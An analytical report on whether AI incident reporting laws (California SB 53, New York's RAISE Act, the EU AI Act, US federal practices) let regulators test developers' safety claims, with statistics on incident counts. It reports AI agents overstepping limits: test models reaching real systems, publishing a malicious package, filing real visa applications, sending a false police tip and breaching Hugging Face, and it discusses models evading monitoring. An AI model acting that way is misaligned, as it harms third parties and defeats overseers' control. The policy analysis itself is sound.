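# Public incident records as a check on AI developers' safety claims

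## Safety claims, incident reports and public registers

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish many statements about how safe their systems are, and governments have begun to require them to report serious incidents. The reports might be used to check the statements. For example, a developer might state that it tests new models in an environment cut off from the internet. If a report later reveals that a model reached a real company's computers from inside such a test, the statement was false at least on that day.

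*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of AI agents that broke their rules, describes four incidents at the developer Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but they reached real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model practises hacking by searching for a hidden piece of text. In one case the model published a malicious software package, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic itself disclosed all four incidents. It matters a great deal whether anyone else could have found them if it had not.

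A safety claim is a developer's or operator's public statement about how safe its system is, or how it controls or tested the system. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety control, though the exact definition varies by law. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A public register is a list of individual reports that a government holds and anyone can read.

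### Four kinds of safety claim

Safety claims differ in what evidence would refute them. The simplest are statements of fact, such as "none of our models has entered an outside system without permission", which one well-documented report refutes. The absence of reports does not confirm such a claim, because an empty register looks the same whether nothing happened or nobody noticed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists treating missing data as absence of harm among the field's basic errors. A careful company will instead write "we are not aware of any such event". To refute that, a critic has to show what the company knew and when. Dates help establish this, and the European Commission's reporting template records the date of detection separately from the incident's start and end dates (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,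 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

A safety claim can also be a rate, such as "fewer than one agent run in a thousand breaks its limits". A record can contradict that claim only if it counts the same kind of event over the same exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which incidents could have occurred. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced both a count and an exposure in July 2026. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, agents in its evaluation took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8% of runs, and there were about 16 such actions per hundred runs. People who quote different ones of these figures will seem to disagree when they do not. The Institute had also deliberately switched internet access on, so its figure could not refute a rate that a developer claims for agents without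 such access. Public sources lack exposure data for most AI harms, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so a count of reports alone cannot refute a claimed rate for those harms.

"We monitor all our agents" is a claim about process, and an agent that ran without a monitor would refute it. An incident report will reveal this only if it describes the controls in place at the time. An incident that monitoring missed is weaker evidence, since a monitor may have been running and failed to catch it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A company could accept that figure and still truthfully say that it monitors everything, though not that its monitoring catches everything. Process claims also have legal consequences in California, where the frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest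 developers of the most capable models to publish their safety procedures. A materially false statement about compliance can cost such a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The hardest claims to test are judgements about future risk, such as "the risk of catastrophic misuse is low". No single event refutes a low probability, and the catastrophe itself would come too late to serve as a check. But incident records can undermine the reasons for the judgement. If a developer rates a risk as low because its models cannot leave their test environment, a near miss in which a model did leave removes that reason, even if nobody was harmed. Near misses are also far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems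 for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm. The most informative event is a precursor, which completes part of a known path to a severe accident, but it can be recognised only if somebody has already worked out that path.

Safety statements often mix these kinds of claim. "Our tests run in isolation from the internet" describes a policy and also asserts a fact about every test. After an incident, the developer can concede that the factual claim was false but defend the policy by saying that the rule was sound and somebody configured one environment wrongly. Whether that defence is a good one depends on how many other environments had the same fault, which a report on a single event may well leave out.

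### The path of a report

Before an event appears in a register, somebody has to detect it, decide that it qualifies, file a report, review the report and publish it. Information can disappear at each step.

AI incidents are most easily missed when the evidence is scattered. Sidhu and colleagues observe that it may sit with partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of applications built on a model, so no one party sees all of it. Where the effects are diffuse, the developer may see nothing and depend on complaints from the people affected. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields have systematic ways of looking for near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

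The company that would have to report an event usually decides whether it qualifies. California's threshold is high. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the state's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and that advocates of regulation want a lower threshold that would include break-ins by AI agents. Vague wording also leads to missed reports. Wei and Heim describe how car makers, under unclear federal rules on which defect documents to submit, denied that there were defects or that the defects concerned safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the same problem the regulator had identified. Precise exemptions can also leave gaps. Where American state laws exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key along with the data.

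A company may fail to file a report even when it knows it must. *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's 2000 report on medical error in the United States, records that Colorado's reporting programme for hospitals and other care facilities received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. The increase probably reflects under-reporting in the early years, when most incidents never reached the register because staff had not detected or reported them. *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?* lists confusion about what to report and worry about liability and public disclosure as barriers. Reporting can be much more complete. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with at least ten other sources supplementing the main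 one. Bird strikes are presumably easier to notice than misbehaviour by an AI agent, and less embarrassing to report.

The Institute of Medicine interviewed 13 states with reporting programmes and found that few of them combined their reports or looked for trends. Many had no money for the work, and several complained that hospitals' reports were inadequate and too variable to compare. Publication was even rarer. Filing a report did not in itself lead to any public release, and Florida could release only a statewide summary. The AI laws have started from a similar position. As Mengesha and colleagues note, neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law requires individual reports to be published.

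If four-fifths of events survived each of the five steps from detection to publication, to use invented numbers, only about a third would reach the public. The losses are unlikely to be random, because a company has the strongest reason to find that an event does not qualify when the event contradicts something the company has said. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that disclosure shaped their set of cases, and they decline to estimate from it how often AI agents misbehave. That restraint seems right, because estimating a rate requires knowing what is missing. A published incident can still refute a statement of fact, however incomplete the rest of the collection is.

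### Who can read the record

How much a report can prove also depends on how the agency that received it publishes it. If the agency publishes individual reports, anyone can compare a named company's statement with a dated event. Anonymised totals are much weaker evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under the state's law, is to publish annual summaries from 2027 that remove names and combine the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). If a summary counted one incident and every developer covered by the law had publicly claimed to have had none that year, readers would know that at least one claim was false, but not which. If even one developer had made no claim, the incident could have been that developer's, so the total would not show that any claim was false.

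When incident files are confidential, only the regulator can check safety claims against them, and the public learns the result only if the regulator acts or chooses to speak. Some arrangements fall between confidentiality and full disclosure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, suggests varying the detail of a report according to whether it is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the event, or for a court. It also advises using coarse categories instead of narrative text to protect privacy. This removes the detail needed to test a claim about process. For example, a reader cannot tell from the category "containment failure" whether the promised monitor was running.

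A confidential reporting system may hide the reporter's identity or the report itself, and these have different drawbacks. Others can still learn from a pilot's account of her own mistake if her name is removed. But a developer's report can be used to check that developer's claims only if the developer is named.

The law can give regulators access to files and the power to punish, which helps them check developers' claims. But Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid soliciting reports that might reflect badly on themselves. Researchers, journalists and other outsiders do not have this reason to hold back, though they depend on what others let them see. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase describe the two main independent collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which both rely on media reports submitted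 by members of the public. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka observe in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that the database has no counterpart to aviation's investigators.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) nonetheless proposes that governments support such databases as a cross-check on what industry reports. An entry can provide that check when a journalist or victim discovered the incident independently, but an entry based on the developer's own announcement cannot show whether the developer announced everything. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies' secrecy leaves safety verification largely to the companies themselves and to contracted evaluators.

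California has been moving towards outside checks, though so far mostly through recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended "trust but verify", with independent verification of safety claims. In November 2026 the governor released recommendations for compulsory independent testing and wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

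### Learning and accountability

Few reporting systems are designed to test companies' claims. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) says the main goals are to raise awareness of risks, improve developers' safety practices, and keep regulators better informed. More generally, reporting is meant either to help others learn from a failure and avoid repeating it, or to hold those responsible accountable.

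The Institute of Medicine thought learning and accountability were compatible in principle but hard to achieve together in practice. Learning depends on candid reports of many minor cases, and people are more candid when a report cannot hurt them, whereas accountability requires names, serious cases and possible penalties. If a regulator invites engineers to report near misses and then fines their employer, they will soon report fewer of them. The Institute therefore recommended a mandatory system for deaths and serious harm, with findings open to the public, and separate voluntary systems for lesser errors, with legal protection for what people report.

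American aviation also separates incident reporting from regulation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the FAA's voluntary reporting system. It removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received over two million reports since 1975. They also show that the model can transfer poorly to other industries, since only 23 of some 800 American railroad companies joined a copy of it.

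The European Union's aviation rules are a partial counterexample. They combine a duty to report with removal of identities and with "just culture", roughly the principle that honest mistakes are not punished. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as proof that a reporting duty and non-punitive treatment can coexist. They can for the person who reports, but this doesn't show that a company will be equally frank when its report may be compared with its own advertising.

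A check on safety claims needs names and dates, as an accountability system does. It also needs complete reporting, which, on this account, comes from promising people that they will face no consequences. How severely these needs conflict in practice is an empirical question, and other industries have decades of experience with it.

### The question and the order of the evidence

The question is whether the incident records that a reporting law produces would look any different if a particular safety claim were false, and whether a regulator or an outsider could see the difference. Whether reporting makes systems safer is a separate question, because a confidential reporting system might prevent many accidents without ever exposing a false claim.

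The AI reporting laws come first, including what they collect and publish, and then what incident counts can prove statistically. Five industries follow, because each has used records differently: in nuclear power, to compare calculated accident risks with reported events; in aviation, to investigate single accidents; in medicine, to audit registers; in cybersecurity, to bring enforcement cases over false security statements; and in automated driving, to compare crash rates with developers' own figures. Studies comparing publication with confidentiality are next, and the frontier AI incidents of 2026 come last, including the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents from OpenAI.

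## What AI reporting laws collect and what they publish

Under the new AI laws, developers publish their safety claims but file their incident reports confidentially, so only regulators can compare the two. How much regulators can learn depends mainly on which events the law requires companies to report and whether the reports must describe the safeguards that failed.

In 2026, Anthropic told a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The episode would refute a claim that test models act only in practice environments. Anthropic told the government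 about it, but California's law did not require it to, and the European Union's probably didn't either.

### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. An Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

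California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires them to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft, respond to incidents and manage the risks of using their own models internally. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, the document developers already publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far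 as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

These documents contain a great many claims about process and risk. The incident reports that might be used to check them cover very little, because only four events count as a "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
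- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

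The first three events require harm. A near miss can qualify only under the fourth, which requires deception. On Hoefer's account, the visa model deceived nobody, so the law did not cover the case. The law also would not cover an agent that leaves its test environment through a network connection somebody forgot to close, unless harm on the required scale followed. California found that even the July breach of Hugging Face fell below its threshold. A developer whose agents repeatedly escaped from their tests could therefore truthfully state that it had no critical safety incidents that year, so the statement would be no evidence that its containment works.

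A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company can meet them even if poor monitoring delays the discovery itself. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Under a rule like California's, the deadline would have run only from late September.

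The law requires the reporting form to include four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list omits the date of discovery, so unless the Office asks for more, it cannot tell from a report whether the developer met the 15-day deadline. The list also omits the safeguards in place at the time, which an official would need to know to test a claim such as "we monitor all our agents". Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they do not have to. CounselStack's copy of the current reporting section in California's code has the same four items and deadlines as the 2025 bill.

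Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A company whose systems an AI agent has broken into can therefore report the incident itself, without waiting for the developer to do so. But Cal OES must review developers' reports, while it only "may" review the public's. Its annual summary will cover only the incidents it has reviewed, so a victim's report could be left out.

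The law's rules on internal use offer the best opportunity to check developers' claims. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, large developers send the Office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. An official could compare a summary that rates this risk as low with an incident that the same company reported the following month. However, only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports about internal use. Those staff would see few of the near misses that could undermine a low rating, because most fall below the threshold for reporting.

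The law exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and employees' whistleblowing reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and other outsiders cannot use that Act to obtain them. The Office or the Attorney General may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The Legislature and the governor will also receive anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first summary might well contain few incidents or none, even if developers had dozens of control failures that the law does not count.

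SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers public statements, such as blog posts, as well as statements to officials. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek.

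An incident will rarely prove a violation by itself, because the law exempts statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an agent escapes through one misconfigured test environment, the developer can argue that its claim to have isolated its tests was an honest mistake. But if it repeats the claim a month after reporting the escape, the report is evidence that it knew the claim was wrong. Incident reports are more useful against claims a company repeats after an incident than against claims it made only before it.

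The governor's recommendations of November 2026 include wider incident reporting, but they are not yet law. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology, starting by 1 January 2027, to recommend annual updates to the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. This requirement does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

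California's legislators deliberately required little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes their strategy as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence base for later regulation. The California report on frontier AI policy by Bommasani and colleagues earlier called this approach "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, sets out the argument. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. Governments need evidence to escape this dilemma, and the companies hold most of the expertise. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The Carnegie team's lead writer, Scott Singer, had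 also helped lead the earlier California report. Since finishing the work, one member of the writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

Critics reply that outsiders cannot verify safety claims against incident reports they cannot read. SB 53 keeps these reports confidential, which adds to the secrecy that Kierans and colleagues criticised. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether a law centred on disclosure deals adequately with catastrophic risk. It scored SB 53 against ten principles from its own framework and found only partial or vague alignment. The scores show that the law falls short of one demanding standard, but they don't measure whether its checks will work.

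Critics are right that outsiders cannot verify developers' incident reports under SB 53. Defenders of the law can answer that nobody promised they could, and that there are reasons for confidentiality. A report may describe a weakness that other attackers could exploit, and companies may write more frankly for an official than for the newspapers. This defence holds if the government can check the reports on the public's behalf, but so far the law provides more for collecting reports than for verifying them. SB 53's reporting section requires the Office of Emergency Services to read developers' reports but gives it no power to demand logs, question engineers or inspect a test environment. The Attorney General can obtain documents in a lawsuit, but needs grounds for suspicion before starting one. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will have to strengthen its ability to evaluate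 AI systems and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, inspired by California's. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, large developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. The state's attorney general can sue developers for failing to submit reports or making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

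New York's deadline is a fifth of California's, but it starts only when the company determines that an incident took place, and a company can delay that determination. The choice of regulator may matter more. New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, supervises banks and insurers and is used to examining companies' internal records, while California's reports go to an agency that mainly handles emergencies.

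Illinois' law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028. An audit could reveal events that a company's staff recorded but never reported. To find them, the auditor would need access to the company's internal logs, including entries that the company judged too minor to report. An audit that only confirmed that the company has a written reporting procedure would add little to what the company already publishes.

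### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in high-risk uses. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

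A serious incident under the Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. But the definition still depends on harm, so the visa applications would probably not have qualified.

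The Act does not define "undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights. An attack by a developer's agents on another company could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

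The Code also asks for much more than California's "short and plain statement". The company should describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, identify any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and include data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. An official can use such a report to test a claim about process, because the company has to explain what happened to the control it promised. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose such a fine for misleading answers to an official request.

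Outsiders gain little from these rules. The Act requires officials to maintain confidentiality, and the Code does not require individual incident reports to be published. The Act's penalties for false information cover what companies tell the authorities, so they would not apply to a developer that exaggerated its safety in an advertisement but answered the AI Office honestly. California's ban would cover such an advertisement if it concerned catastrophic risk, but the state's officials are less well equipped to discover that it was false.

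Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of them, within 10 days for a death, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk rules on which this duty depends until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 will therefore produce little evidence about developers' safety claims before 2028.

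### Federal guidance and bills in the United States

American developers have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as the Singaporean news channel CNA explained in September 2026. In October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents.

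National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' definitions. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

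The federal definition of a control incident does not depend on harm, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like one. This makes the definition far better suited than California's to testing a claim that agents stay within their assigned tasks. However, the word "uninstructed" excludes actions an attacker directed. If someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat this as the agent's own departure from its task. A record of control incidents would therefore be of little use for judging how well a developer's agents resist manipulation.

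The agencies also recommend that operators keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, preserve the model and its test environment for investigators, and have humans verify the key facts. After strengthening their controls, operators should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Anyone with access to such records could establish whether the promised monitor was running, but the company keeps the records and decides whether to share information about incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the last practice is to share details with the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. A company could report only its more flattering incidents without breaking any rule, although general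 criminal law forbids knowingly false statements to federal agencies.

It is also unclear how well the government could use the reports. NIST's centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. NIST does plan to study what AI incident reports should contain and to revise its general guidance on incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

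The White House has described reporting as a duty. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the first action of its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an account by Axios, noted that the government had not specified how it would monitor compliance or punish failures.

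The task force adopted its charter a few days later, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. It told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

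By November, the task force had asked federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months to encourage reporting. *US Recommendation to AI Companies on Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, attributed this to an unnamed official and added that Michael was still working on the reporting protocols. A rule that limits penalties for those who report is called a safe harbour, and it is meant to ease the conflict between candour and accountability, which Hoefer also describes. But agencies that give up penalties in exchange for candour also give up part of their ability to act when a report contradicts something the company has said.

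In early December the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House announced no date for incident reporting.

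Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would create a firmer duty. Developers of models designated by the Department of Commerce would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, this includes a model's attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of its weights, and evidence that it can speed up the development of more powerful AI. Developers would have to report these even if no one was injured. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours, so the information would also reach people outside the executive branch. Moran's announcement doesn't mention a public register.

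The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would combine incident reports with reviews by independent verification organisations. It would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A narrower Senate bill, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to make its largest AI suppliers report anything that poses an acute national security risk within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027,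 but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

A federal standard could also reduce what California receives. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, even if it doesn't require reports to California. The October practices probably wouldn't qualify, because they leave reporting to the company's discretion. A federal statute with a seven-day reporting deadline might qualify, and California officials could then lose the incident reports they need to check the safety frameworks published under SB 53.

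The main reporting regimes compared as follows in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reads it | What the public sees | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents, most of which require harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; another authority in urgent cases | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, including for public statements |
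| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Safety incidents, under a law similar to California's | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No individual reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading answers to official requests |
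| EU Article 73 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | No individual reports | Up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading answers to official requests |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or evaluate AI agents | Control incidents and near misses | None | NIST's AI centre and the NSA | Whatever the company chooses to share | None of their own; general criminal law applies |
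| White House demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | Federal officials; process still in design | Nothing specified | None announced |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days from discovery | Commerce; congressional leaders in the gravest cases | No register announced | None announced |

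## What incident counts can and cannot show about a safety claim

Officials may want to use the incident reports they receive to test a claimed failure rate. In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its agents have at most one serious control failure per 100,000 runs, and the agents completed 300,000 runs last year. If the claim is true, the expected number of failures is at most three, though the actual number could be higher or lower by chance. The officials might have received no reports, six, or eight, and each number would support a different conclusion.

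### An empty register

If every run has the same small probability p of a serious failure, and runs do not affect one another, then the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the failure rate at the value that would give a year with no failures only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 300,000 runs, the limit is one failure per 100,000, which is the rate the developer claimed. If the developer reported every failure, an empty register would therefore only just support the claim.

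A developer with a failure rate above this upper bound would have less than one chance in 20 of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. That does not make the claim 95% likely to be true.

The rule comes from medicine, where the usual approximate formulas for confidence intervals don't work when no adverse events have occurred. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that researchers who had seen no events often gave no interval at all. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have had no deaths or even no complications in keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only injury rates above about 3%.

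The calculation changes if some failures go unreported. Suppose the developer detects and reports only a quarter of its failures. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of one report per 100,000 runs, but the failure rate could be as high as four per 100,000. In general, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n divided by the share of failures that reach the register. Outsiders rarely know that share. If the developer's monitoring cannot detect a certain kind of failure, the share for that kind is zero, and an empty register gives no upper bound on how often such failures happen.

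*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds, though they look cautious, can backfire when people reuse them in decisions. For example, a second developer with 30,000 runs and no failures would have an upper bound of ten per 100,000, ten times the first developer's, only because it has completed fewer runs. A regulator that inspected the developer with the higher bound would choose the second, which might well be the safer one. The article recommends combining the data with everything already known about the likely rate. This is sensible for many decisions but harder to do when checking a developer's claim, because much of what anyone knows about the system comes from the developer.

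### When there are some reports

If the expected number of failures is m, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures as e^(−m) × m^k / k!. In the invented example, m is 3 if the developer's true failure rate equals the highest rate its claim allows. The probability of six or more failures is then about 0.084. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so six reports do not refute the claim, although they are twice the expected number. The probability of seven or more is about 0.034, and of eight or more about 0.012, so eight verified reports would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

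Under-reporting would strengthen this conclusion. The regulator expected three reports on the assumption that every failure would reach it. If some failures go unreported, a true claim should produce even fewer reports, which makes eight less likely. If the regulator knew that it received only a quarter of failures, it would expect 0.75 reports, and three would be enough to refute the claim (the probability of three or more would be about 0.041). The regulator can therefore count eight reports against the developer without knowing how many others are missing, though it would need to know that most failures reach it before counting an empty register in the developer's favour.

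Under-reporting still protects developers whose claims are false, because the regulator is less likely to receive enough reports to contradict them. The table gives the probability that the regulator would receive at least seven reports from 300,000 runs.

| True failures per 100,000 runs | With complete reporting | With a quarter reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the claim is just true) | 3% | under 0.1% |
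| 2 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 95% | 3% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 39% |

If a developer's agents fail twice as often as it claims, the year's incident reports would probably not be enough to refute the claim, even if the developer reported every failure. If it reported only a quarter of its failures, the reports would probably not be enough even if the true failure rate were eight times the claimed rate.

The reports also have to describe separate events of the kind the claim covers. Duplicates can greatly inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news-based monitor of AI incidents and found 77 entries for 2025 in which chatbots had apparently contributed to self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained.

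Separate failures may have a single cause. If somebody leaves one network connection open and eight agents escape through it, the developer has had eight failed runs but only one misconfiguration. The Poisson calculation assumes failures are independent, so it would exaggerate the evidence in this case. A regulator would need to read the reports, not just count them, to notice this.

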